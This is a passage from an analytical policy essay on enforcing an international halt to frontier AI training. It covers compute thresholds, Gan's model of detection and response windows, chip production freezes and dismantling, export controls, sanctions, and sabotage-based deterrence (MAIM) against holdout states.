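| Yearly fall in required compute | Devices needed today | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 350–700 million | 100–210 million | 46–92 million | 6–12 million |
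| 3× | 350–700 million | 13–26 million | 1.4–2.9 million | 6,000–12,000 |
| 10× | 350–700 million | 350,000–700,000 | 3,500–7,000 | under 1 |

If a dangerous system needs ten times as much compute as today's frontier models, every figure is ten times higher, and building one at present would take at least half the devices on earth. The figures also depend on small devices benefiting from better methods as much as data centres do, which is doubtful because many past improvements worked best at large scale.

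However, a network of gaming PCs would need far fewer machines than a network of average devices. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of consumer PC hardware. At that ratio, a few hundred thousand PCs could do the arithmetic for a Grok 4-sized run in a year if they worked together perfectly. That is about a thousandth of the number in the table. Part of the difference presumably comes from slow connections and part from the weakness of phones and cheap laptops. Better methods for linking the PCs would further reduce the number needed.

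Astral Codex Ten discusses a different danger, that people will own many more devices. Without an economic boom, the computing power of consumer hardware would double by the mid-2030s. If it seemed on track to double, Plan A would have governments cap production and let manufacturers trade permits, or require new chips that cannot train AI. But doubling the world's devices only halves the share that a project needs, and algorithms would do the same in under eight months if their efficiency tripled each year. The trigger for redesigning consumer chips should therefore depend on algorithms as well as sales. It would also have to come years early, because people would keep using their old devices after the new ones went on sale.

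### Does a training ban need a surveillance state?

At the DealBook Summit in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. Under his proposal, developers could still sell access to existing models, and narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, would be exempt. Neuralink co-founder Max Hodak replied that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

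Alexander had answered the same objection to Plan A in July. Under that plan, chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and submit to inspections. An H100 costs about $40,000, so an ordinary person would never have to register anything. Alexander, a psychiatrist, compares this to American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which are a nuisance for doctors and pharmacists but have not produced a police state. There are fewer chip factories than drug factories, and they belong to bigger companies, so they should be easier to regulate. Alexander guesses that the rules would make the AI chip industry more heavily regulated than about 95% of industries in the United States.

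The US government has already provided some evidence for this. In January 2026, as part of a policy of selling some chips to China, it required chipmakers to check their customers' identities and physical security, and hardly anyone noticed.

Alexander describes what inspectors would do in the first years of a halt more accurately than Hodak does. Hendrycks's proposal covers only the biggest training runs, which need tens of thousands of specialised chips. Inspectors can find those without reading anyone's messages or searching anyone's laptop.

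The comparison with Xanax is imperfect because governments might not tolerate even one illegal superintelligence project. They tolerate many people obtaining drugs like Xanax illegally because each pill does limited harm. Alexander also mentions cocaine, which governments tried to stamp out with surprise raids on homes and drug-sniffing dogs at airports. Enforcement becomes more intrusive the less evasion a government thinks it can tolerate, and it can tolerate less as training becomes cheaper.

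MIRI accepts this point. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research partly because consumer computers "would eventually become dangerous" otherwise. Restricting research also involves some surveillance, but of thousands of specialists instead of billions of people.

Alexander and Hodak can therefore both be right, but about different times, with Hodak's view applying later. To date the change roughly, suppose that governments would notice an illegal network of more than 10,000 ordinary devices but could miss a smaller one. On the table's assumptions, a network of that size could train a model as capable as today's best about ten years from now if the compute needed falls threefold a year, and less than five years from now if it falls tenfold. If research restrictions hold the rate to 1.5-fold, that point would be at least 26 years away. Clusters of 16 unregistered H100s would become a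 problem sooner, after about eight years at the threefold rate, so governments would have to search offices and garages for them before they worried about phones.

Those dates apply only to training. If a company published a model that was dangerous just to run, monitoring users would be the only way to stop people from using their copies, whatever the date.

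## Would a violation be found and answered in time?

Finding a violation only helps if other governments can still do something about it. Let $D$ be the time from the start of a violation until they discover it, $\ell$ the time they then need to respond, and $w$ the response window. Enforcement works if

$$D + \ell < w.$$

Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, the formal part of a response could take little more than a week. A government accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the treaty's Executive Council, the council can order an inspection, and the host government must let the inspectors in within 24 hours. However, the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory, and the other country would then have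 to rely on its own intelligence.

Detection is likely to take much longer, since a covert project might stay hidden for years. Whether that is too long depends on the response window, which is how long a country would still have time to respond if its rival secretly carried on developing AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to calculate this window. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two rival countries that agree to pause AI development.

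### How quickly could a follower catch up?

Gan measures capability on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning, and at 1 it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leading country is at $F$ and the follower at $F_B$. The follower's speed is

$$\dot F_B = a_B\,e^{\gamma_B t}\,\frac{\phi(F_B)}{\phi(0)} + \delta\,\max(F - F_B,\,0).$$

The first term is the follower's own research. Its speed starts at $a_B$ and grows at the rate $\gamma_B$ as the country gets more chips. It also rises as the follower's AI gets better at helping with research. Gan represents this help by $\phi$, which is ten times as high at the top of the scale as at the bottom. The second term is diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share $\delta$ of the gap each month and stops when the follower catches up.

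Now suppose the leader halts with a gap of $G_0$. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed $a$, the gap $G$ shrinks at the rate $a + \delta G$ and disappears after

$$T^* = \frac{\ln(1+u)}{\delta}, \qquad u = \frac{\delta G_0}{a}.$$

Here $u$ is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt.

A follower that is six months behind might seem to need six months to catch up. It needs longer, because there is less left to copy as the gap closes. Suppose the follower had been keeping pace with the leader at one unit of capability a month, with 0.8 coming from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. Once it has closed half the gap, diffusion provides only 0.4, and its speed falls to 0.6. By the end it is moving at little more than 0.2. In general, the catch-up time exceeds the original lead by a factor of

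$$\frac{(1+u)\ln(1+u)}{u}.$$

In this example $u$ is 4 and the factor is about two, so a six-month lead lasts twelve months.

Gan started with the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time and calculated the diffusion from them. Both figures are judgement-based estimates by forecasters at the AI Futures Project. In the full model, where compute grows, they imply that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion. A six-month lag is plausible, since Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts China about seven months behind the United States. The twelve-month catch-up time is harder to check because no leading country has ever halted AI development.

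### How much monitoring is enough?

If both countries pause, the gap stays where it is, but each might gain by continuing in secret. Gan gives each country a payoff for every outcome:

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It breaks out secretly and its rival doesn't respond ($B$) | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause ($C$) | 2.5 |
| Both countries race ($R$) | 1.0 |
| It keeps pausing while its rival advances ($S$) | 0.6 |

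These numbers combine the value of surviving, the value of controlling advanced AI, the cost of development and the risk of catastrophe. Gan sets that risk at 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Each country prefers a joint pause to a race, but would do better still by breaking out successfully.

Suppose monitoring would detect a secret breakout at an average rate of $m$ times a month. The chance of detecting it within the response window is then $1 - e^{-mw}$. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both countries are in a race. If it doesn't, the cheater gets $B$. A country will therefore keep to the agreement if

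$$C \ge e^{-mw}B + \left(1-e^{-mw}\right)R,$$

which rearranges to

$$m \ge \frac{\xi}{w}, \qquad \xi = \ln\frac{B-R}{C-R}.$$

The quantity $\xi$ measures how tempting a breakout is. Halving the window doubles the monitoring needed to deter one.

Monitoring also costs money. If each country pays $\eta m$, it will join only if $C - \eta m$ is at least $R$, the payoff from racing. So there is an upper limit as well:

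$$\frac{\xi}{w} \le m \le \frac{C-R}{\eta}.$$

Both countries must satisfy both conditions. In Gan's baseline, $\xi$ is $\ln(2.2/1.5)$, or 0.383, and $\eta$ is 27. With a twelve-month window, deterrence requires a monitoring rate of at least 0.0319 a month, and the countries would accept up to 0.0556, so an agreement is possible. The two limits are equal when the window is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

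The required rate gives a 32% chance of discovering a secret breakout within a year. The 20% yearly chance used earlier to illustrate a covert project's prospects would be too low. With Gan's payoffs, that chance would deter cheating only if the response window were about 21 months.

### Why time runs out

Gan assumes that each country's stock of compute doubles every six months, even during the pause, because companies still want chips to serve customers. Research has diminishing returns, so the speed of research at a given capability doubles only once a year. A follower that breaks the pause later starts from the same capability but with more chips, so it catches up sooner. Its catch-up time, which is also the leader's time to respond, falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two.

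It passes the critical window of 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs more than the countries gain from cooperating, so they would no longer agree to pay for it. Neither country has become more capable in the meantime, so a government that watched only the capability gap would have no warning that the agreement was about to fail.

The date moves a great deal when the assumptions change:

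| Change to the baseline | Last month in which cooperation works |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never works |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower does as much safety research as leader | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much compute as leader | Never works |

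In Gan's example of a three-year pause, the model extends only to month 31.8, because after that the pause would end on schedule before a cheater could catch up. Verified safety research makes the joint pause safer and therefore more valuable, which reduces the temptation to cheat and increases what each country will pay for monitoring.

In the baseline, each month of delay in restarting shortens the agreement by about four months, so the rules on leaving matter. Finke recommends that a country give four months' notice before withdrawing, because a state outside the agreement might obtain enough chips to match the leaders, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. With that notice, the members should be free to resume work by the time the outsider is ready. MIRI's draft requires a longer notice period of a year because the departing country has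 to give up its large clusters first.

Neither period would suit a country that has just caught its rival cheating. In Gan's example, cooperation would work only until about month four if that country had to wait four months before restarting, and would not work at all if it had to wait twelve. A treaty that relies on the threat of a restart should let the other side resume immediately after a proven violation and keep the notice period for other withdrawals.

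### How much weight can the dates bear?

The payoffs are the weakest part of the model. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control and calls the whole calibration illustrative. If governments valued control twice as much, the critical window would rise to 8.9 months and cooperation would end around month 11. The finding that the response window shrinks and deterrence becomes harder as long as a potential cheater's compute keeps growing is more reliable than the date.

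Deterrence is also a weaker goal than prevention. The minimum monitoring rate deters a government with the assumed payoffs, but a breakout would still have a 68% chance of succeeding. A government that was more desperate, or thought AI less dangerous, might try anyway. To reduce the chance of success to 10% within a twelve-month window, the countries would need six times as much monitoring, far more than they are willing to buy in the baseline. With the most they would buy, reaching 10% would require a 41-month window. This gap between deterrence and prevention is serious for anyone who thinks a single successful project could kill everyone.

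The threat to restart may not be credible either. If a race is very likely to end in disaster, a country that catches its rival cheating might prefer to keep waiting. When Gan replaces the baseline risks with those from the simulated scenario, where a race has an 80% chance of catastrophe, the threat isn't credible until 6.1 months in, once safety research has made a race less deadly. The agreement then works only until month 10.4. So the threat of a race becomes less reliable the more dangerous people think a race would be. MIRI's treaty avoids that problem by having other countries stop the violator instead of joining the race, though they must be willing to use force if necessary.

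### Overtaking or danger?

Gan ends the response window when the follower overtakes the paused leader, which may not be the right moment. In the model, a follower that cheats from the first day gets ahead after a year, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. Gan acknowledges that the breakout would not be decisive if finishing first were what mattered. It would be decisive only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it to gain a military advantage.

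People who fear loss of control care about a different moment, when the violator can build a dangerous system. If governments halt development well below that point, the violator reaches it only after overtaking the others, because it has nobody to copy for the rest of the work. Gan's fitted values imply that a follower cheating from the first day, with no response from anyone, would take about four years to reach the top of the scale, compared with 12 months to catch up. A follower that started two years into the pause would take a little over two years, compared with 5.74 months to catch up. But if dangerous capability lies only slightly above the level at which everyone stopped, there is little extra time.

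These figures are for a weak violator. In Gan's baseline, the follower does its own research only as fast as it could with 1.7% of the leader's compute. That is reasonable for a project using only hidden chips, since Astral Codex Ten expects Plan A's inspectors to miss at most 1.5% of China's chips. A country that also used its declared chips would be much faster. In two of Gan's variants, the follower does research as fast as it could with 7% and 18% of the leader's compute, and at the start of the pause, catching up would take 9.1 and 7.6 months respectively. Cooperation then ends in month 8 or as early as month 2.5.

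However, a country can hardly use its declared chips in secret. Inspectors at the data centres should quickly notice that something is wrong, or that their hosts have locked them out, which would leave most of the window for a response. A project on hidden chips is slower but could go unnoticed for much longer. An agreement needs an adequate margin in both cases, but Gan's model doesn't distinguish between them because it uses a single detection rate for every kind of breakout.

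### What if the supply of chips stopped growing?

There is a time limit only because the follower's compute keeps growing. The table shows the results for other growth rates, with Gan's other fitted values unchanged. The last column shows how long a follower would take to reach the top of the scale if it cheated from the start and nobody ever responded.

| Yearly growth in follower's compute | Catch-up time at start (months) | Month when it falls to 6.89 months | Years to top of scale |
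|---|---|---|---|
| 4× (Gan's baseline) | 12.0 | 19 | 4.0 |
| 3× | 12.5 | 25 | 4.6 |
| 2× | 13.3 | 42 | 6.2 |
| 1.5× | 14.0 | 74 | 8.3 |
| None | 15.1 | Never | 21 |

Under a complete freeze, the leader's time to respond stays at about 15 months however long the pause lasts, and a violator with few chips would need two decades to reach the top of the scale. Even a late freeze helps. If governments stopped the growth after one year, the catch-up time at that point would rise from 8.6 months to about 10.4 and remain there.

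Gan's baseline growth rate may also be too high. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that the cost of OpenAI's compute stock has been growing about 2.2-fold a year. Because chips are also getting cheaper, that means roughly threefold annual growth in computing power. Growth would probably slow further during a pause, because companies would have no larger models to train.

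But only the compute that a violator can use matters. If registers and factory inspections work, new chips go to monitored sites and the hidden stock hardly grows, even while the world's total rises quickly. Gan's clock would then nearly stop for a covert project, even without a production freeze. Plan A's five-year pause could therefore hold if inspectors kept almost all the new chips out of secret projects and the arrangements for destroying the rest worked when someone defected. If either failed, the building programme would make a breakout much faster.

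Better algorithms can limit how long the agreement lasts even if nobody makes another chip. Gan's equation has no separate term for outside research that continues during a pause, but a method that doubles what a developer gets from each operation has much the same effect as doubling the chips. The third and fourth rows of the table can therefore stand for a world with no new hardware in which algorithms improve twofold or 1.5-fold a year. On those assumptions, the agreement would last between three and a half and six years, which is much longer than nineteen months but well short of the decades MIRI wants.

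MIRI's draft treaty would let the Executive Council cap yearly chip production at a level that allows companies to replace old chips and expand modestly, but prevents any country from building up enough capacity for a rapid breakout. The draft is stricter about the machines that make chips than about the chips themselves. Scher and colleagues point out that a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can supply new ones for many. They worry in particular about a country that joins the treaty, builds a chip industry and then leaves. They say governments could ban new AI chips altogether if inspectors could not track production.

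### Should governments dismantle the chips?

A more drastic measure would be to destroy the existing chips as well. This would lengthen the breakout time, the time a country would need to build a dangerous system after deciding to. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments decommissioned both the chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. Other governments would have years to notice and intervene. A contributor to the discussion of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI's research agenda, makes the same argument and adds that dangerous work without advanced chips would be very easy to detect.

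Destroying the chips without closing the factories that make them would achieve much less. Rebuilding the chip industry would take a decade, but a country that could still buy or make chips might recover within a year or two. Finke reports that the fastest planned construction of a site drawing a gigawatt takes twelve months.

Gan's model can't be used to estimate how long dismantling would delay the follower. If governments destroyed 99% of the follower's chips at the start and production stayed frozen, the equation would still give a catch-up time of only about 35 months, because its diffusion term doesn't depend on chips. The follower in the model keeps absorbing the leader's knowledge at the same rate, whereas a real country needs chips to use what it copies. MIRI's estimate of a decade, which is a judgement rather than a calculation, is more believable for a world without chips.

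MIRI decided against dismantling chips. It thinks governments can track chips and check how people use them, so the longer breakout time from dismantling is not clearly worth losing every AI service that depends on them. A treaty that lets members keep their chips also gives countries a reason to join. Scher and colleagues admit that their choice could leave the breakout time too short, and say they are balancing effectiveness against what governments might accept.

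That judgement depends on how far AI has advanced when the halt begins. *AI Breakout Time*, an essay from September 2026, proposes setting the limits by working backwards from the time enforcers need. The 2015 nuclear deal similarly aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. The essay recommends a target of two to three years for AI. Estimates of AI progress are so uncertain that a country thought to be three years away might be only one year away, and slow institutions need about a year at minimum. A one-year target could leave them only four months.

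Governments could reach the target by allowing fewer chips or weaker models. In the essay's example, permitting OpenAI's GPT-6 with a given number of chips might be about as risky as permitting Anthropic's less capable Fable 5.0 with twice as many. The models matter because they help with AI research, so getting from 80% to 100% of the way to a dangerous system could take less time than getting from 60% to 80%. Even if a model is safe to use, there might be too little time to stop someone from improving it. The essay suggests destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5.1.

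This is a better way to set limits than freezing everything at the current frontier, because it starts from the condition that enforcement has to meet. It has two practical weaknesses. Destroying the best closed models cannot set anyone back further than the best open-weight models, which are only months behind. Nobody can prove that a developer has deleted every copy, so each government would suspect the other of keeping some. Inspectors can count chips much more easily than copies of a file, so most of any extra breakout time would have to come from hardware.

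A freeze on chip production would be the natural first step, because it keeps the window for finding and answering a violation from shrinking without taking AI away from people who already use it. The stock of chips would then decline as they wore out. Dismantling chips makes more sense if governments discover that the permitted models are already close to dangerous, because a violator could then build a dangerous model in less than the few years the hardware would take to fail.

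## What can be done about a state that openly refuses?

Inspectors can only visit countries that let them in. A state that never joins a halt agreement, or that leaves one, has no duty to register its chips and may develop AI openly. Other governments then have to persuade it, keep chips away from it, punish it or stop it by force.

The chances of stopping a holdout depend mostly on which state is refusing. If the United States and China both enforce the limit, the holdout is a weaker country that gets its chips from them or their allies. If one of the two is the holdout, the other faces a nuclear-armed rival with its own AI industry. MIRI expects both to join its proposed treaty early, so its plans for countries outside the treaty mainly concern weaker ones.

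A weak holdout can cause trouble without coming close to superintelligence. MIRI points out that AI researchers could move to such a state, member governments could secretly send forbidden work there, and companies that ignore safety could undercut those that don't. Researchers there could also keep finding ways to build a dangerous system with fewer chips, which would help holdouts everywhere.

### Benefits for joining

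MIRI's proposal would let members use the coalition's computing clusters for harmless purposes and would help poorer countries pay for monitoring. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which about 190 states have joined, offers a similar exchange. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and in return get access to civilian nuclear technology.

Bargains with individual states have gone further. In the 1990s Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine handed over the Soviet warheads on their territory in return for money and security assurances, and in 2003 Libya gave up its weapons programme to end its isolation. South Korea and Taiwan had already dropped their own programmes under pressure from the United States, which they relied on for defence. South Africa, the only country to have built its own bombs and then dismantled them, did so around 1990, as the wars near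 its borders were ending.

Such a bargain is difficult because whoever offers it has to honour it for decades. Russia gave Ukraine assurances in 1994 and invaded twenty years later. NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Libya's leader in 2011. The 1994 Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its reactors in exchange for fuel and the promise of new power stations, collapsed after about eight years. A government deciding whether to give up advanced AI would know this history.

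A government that fears losing control of superintelligence needs less persuading to pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause, to find when pausing is in a state's own interest. The leading state may pause from a position of strength, while the state behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up. The countries just behind the leaders may therefore most need an inducement to pause.

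A milder limit could also attract members. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that proposals would start regulating training runs at thresholds from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A government that rejects a low threshold might accept a higher one. But each tenfold increase reduces the safety margin by about two years if the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year.

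### Export controls

Most potential holdouts can't make AI chips, since only a handful of companies make the necessary machines, processors and memory. MIRI thinks that if the United States, China and their close allies acted together, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware.

Nuclear exporters never had that much control. They began to coordinate after India's first nuclear test in 1974, but Pakistan built centrifuges from designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A good machine shop can make many centrifuge parts but not an advanced chip.

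AI is harder to restrict in other ways. A bomb physically requires a minimum amount of uranium or plutonium, but nobody knows of any such minimum for training compute. Each additional bomb also takes more material, whereas a finished AI model is a file that any number of holdouts could copy.

Suppose a refusing state already has 10,000 H100-equivalents and an embargo keeps it from getting more. On the assumptions used earlier, a 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP run takes 79,000 H100-equivalents for a year. The state could start an equivalent run after 1.9 years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, or after 5.1 years if it falls 1.5-fold. If a fifth of the state's chips also fail each year, those figures become 2.4 and 11.3 years. With that failure rate, if the compute needed falls less than 1.25-fold a year, the state loses chips faster than algorithms improve and can never start an equivalent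 run. An embargo is therefore far more effective if governments also slow algorithmic progress.

American controls on chip exports to China are the main test so far, although their target is a great power. China still makes far fewer AI chips than the United States and its allies, but smugglers have supplied about a third of China's computing power. The controls reduce American companies' sales and give China a reason to build its own chip industry. They also cause a diplomatic problem, because if the United States uses them both to stay ahead of China and to make AI safer, Chinese officials can't easily tell which goal it is pursuing.

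### Sanctions

MIRI would ban imports of AI services from states that stay outside and, if necessary, add wider economic sanctions and visa bans. It cites North Korea and Iran as good examples of how the world can deal with countries that pursue a dangerous technology.

The nuclear precedents are not encouraging. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006, and has kept its weapons despite sanctions from most of the world. Sanctions helped bring Iran to the 2015 nuclear deal, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and Iran expanded its uranium enrichment again. India and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, both tested weapons in 1998. The United States lifted most of the resulting sanctions within about three years, partly because it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. Israel also stayed outside the treaty, and its allies have never punished it for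 its undeclared arsenal.

Sanctions hurt ordinary people, often more than their rulers. Countries that impose sanctions also lose trade and risk retaliation. Iran's obvious way to retaliate was to close the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes.

Non-proliferation has still worked better than many people expected. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and only nine have them today. But four of the nine built theirs outside the NPT or after leaving it. The world has survived these failures because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A similar record with AI would not be good enough if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone.

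The same record looks much better if the goal is delay. Iran started its programme in the 1980s and had still not tested a bomb forty years later. Sanctions, sabotage, diplomacy and Iran's own caution all contributed, but nobody can say how much each did.

### Sabotage and military force

Governments have attacked the nuclear programmes of countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. The first target was a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway that the Allies believed Germany's programme depended on. A commando raid in 1942 failed. In November 1943, aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs and set production back by a few months. When the Germans tried to move the heavy water out of Norway in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it.

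Later sabotage has been less violent, but its effects have also been limited. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged centrifuges in Iran around 2010, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025).

In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective because bombs missed or the attackers didn't know where the important sites were. In 1991, for instance, some Iraqi facilities survived because the United States was unaware of them. Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 were easier because each country's programme had one main facility. The study predates the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

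Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that the attacks that caused delay came well before the target was close to a bomb, when international law gives the attacker the least justification. A halt agreement would face the same problem. The best time to destroy a data centre is before anyone has trained a dangerous model in it, when its owner can say it is for ordinary business.

Strikes on nuclear facilities have sometimes killed few people directly. Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The greater danger is that a strike will start a war. In the 1980s India's prime minister approved an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant, then called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann thinks the attack could well have led to war.

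Past decisions about attacking nuclear programmes may indicate whether governments would take that risk over AI. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps studied every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a country attacked a nuclear programme or seriously considered it. They found that governments act when they think the target is dangerous enough, and that fear of retaliation or condemnation does not deter them. Some cases suggest otherwise. Fuhrmann says that the likely military consequences helped dissuade the United States from bombing China in the 1960s and North Korea in 1994, and that President George W. Bush refused to bomb Syria's reactor because of the political "blowback". The study may understate how much such fears deter governments because it counts serious plans along with actual attacks.

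An attack on AI hardware would do more lasting damage than an attack on a reactor if an embargo kept the target from replacing its chips. Destroying a fraction $f$ of the chips delays the date at which the rest can complete a given training run by

$$\frac{-\ln(1-f)}{\ln r}$$

years, where $r$ is the yearly fall in the compute needed.

| Share of chips destroyed | Delay at 1.5× | Delay at 3× | Delay at 10× |
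|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 3 months | 1 month | under 1 month |
| 50% | 1.7 years | 8 months | 4 months |
| 90% | 5.7 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 99% | 11.4 years | 4.2 years | 2 years |

Sabotage as limited as Stuxnet would achieve almost nothing. Destroying 90% of the state's chips would delay it by years. Destroying that many is realistic if they sit in a few large buildings, but much less so if the state has scattered them. Even a strike that destroyed every chip would leave the state with its researchers, its methods and any copies of its models stored elsewhere.

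In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that countries in a halt agreement should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The United States and China could carry out such a strike against a small state with the aircraft and intelligence they already have, without superhuman AI.

### When the holdout is the United States or China

These measures are much weaker when the United States and China use them against each other. China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 200 times the number in the embargo example, so cutting off new chips would not stop it soon. China has even less leverage over the United States, whose companies design most AI chips and whose allies make them. China's best source of economic pressure is probably its control of rare earths, which it restricted exports of in 2025. Either country could also veto sanctions in the UN Security Council.

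Military history offers little guidance here, because nearly all the strikes Fuhrmann describes hit countries without nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China's first test in 1964, and the Soviet Union considered it in 1969, when China already had the bomb, but neither went ahead.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the two powers would restrain each other anyway. A country with sole control of superintelligence might develop weapons that overcame its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Those rivals could not trust it to hold back, so they would sabotage its project before it finished. Since each side could expect this, neither would try to build superintelligence alone. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

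Under MAIM, a government would start with covert sabotage. If that failed, it would move to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres. As a last resort, it could attack targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to reduce the risk of accidental war by explaining these steps in advance, building data centres away from cities, and agreeing on ways to monitor each other's data centres.

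MAIM's name echoes the mutually assured destruction of the Cold War, but a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state acts before its rival succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, therefore reject some of the objections in Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. One is the difficulty of proving who carried out an attack, which doesn't prevent the sabotage from stopping the project.

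### Would the threat of sabotage work?

Critics doubt that governments could agree on what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks's example of a red line is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing AI research without people. MIRI thinks waiting until then would be dangerously late, and that a country could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Christiano's description of increasingly automated AI development suggests that developers have moved toward that line since MIRI wrote this in April 2025.

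Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts leave months or years between full automation and superintelligence. They also argue that vague threats can deter. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid. The comparison is imperfect because everyone would notice a national blackout, while a company can automate its research without any visible event.

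A government also has to know what its rival is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) notes that DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials, and warns that one side might see chips meant for an ordinary cloud service and wrongly conclude that the other is rushing to build superintelligence. As an invented example, suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that the rival is rushing to build it. Spies notice 80% of the time when it is, and raise a false alarm 10% of the time when it isn't. About seven in ten alarms would then be false. False alarms will outnumber real ones whenever such rushes are rare and spies are only fairly reliable.

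Inspections would reduce the errors, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to push governments into accepting them. MIRI considers this circular, since a government would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja argue more convincingly that the largest data centres are too big and hot to hide easily, at least for now.

Sabotage may also fail to stop a determined state. MIRI's essay reports that in simulation exercises, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both but never halted either. A group at RAND, an American research institute, adds that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Let $V$ be the value of success, $c$ the cost of the project and $s$ the chance that sabotage stops it. If losing the project is the only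 penalty, trying is worthwhile whenever

$$(1-s)V > c.$$

If a state values success at 100 times the cost of its project, sabotage has to work more than 99% of the time to deter it. The alternative is a harsher penalty, such as attacks on unrelated targets, but MIRI warns that this makes uncontrolled escalation much more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats are useful even against a state that keeps going, because it would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

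The danger of escalation is the most serious objection. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares an AI race with a nuclear standoff. Let $\pi$ be the chance that a nuclear first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, $D$ the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and $I$ the cost of attacking. Striking first pays only if the prize is larger than

$$V^* = \frac{I+(1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

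With $I = 1$ and $D = 1{,}000$, a strike with a 10% chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds about 9,000, so fear of retaliation deters it. The paper argues that this deterrent disappears in an AI race because nobody could retaliate against a winner that dominates everyone.

Hendrycks and Khoja would say that MAIM doesn't need retaliation because it stops a winner from emerging. But that rewards whoever acts first, possibly on poor information. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that if companies learned to protect their projects from sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, a situation they call dangerously unstable.

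Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably reply that a race to superintelligence would tempt governments to attack each other even if no one had a theory about it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) support the claim that a race would create this temptation. They point out that rivals cannot count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, so both might enter a war expecting to win.

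Other researchers would try to reduce the temptation. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States convince its rivals that it would not use an AI advantage to dominate them. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the United States better able to withstand whatever AI its rivals build, without trying to slow anyone down. These measures might prevent a war, but they do not stop a holdout from building AI it can't control.

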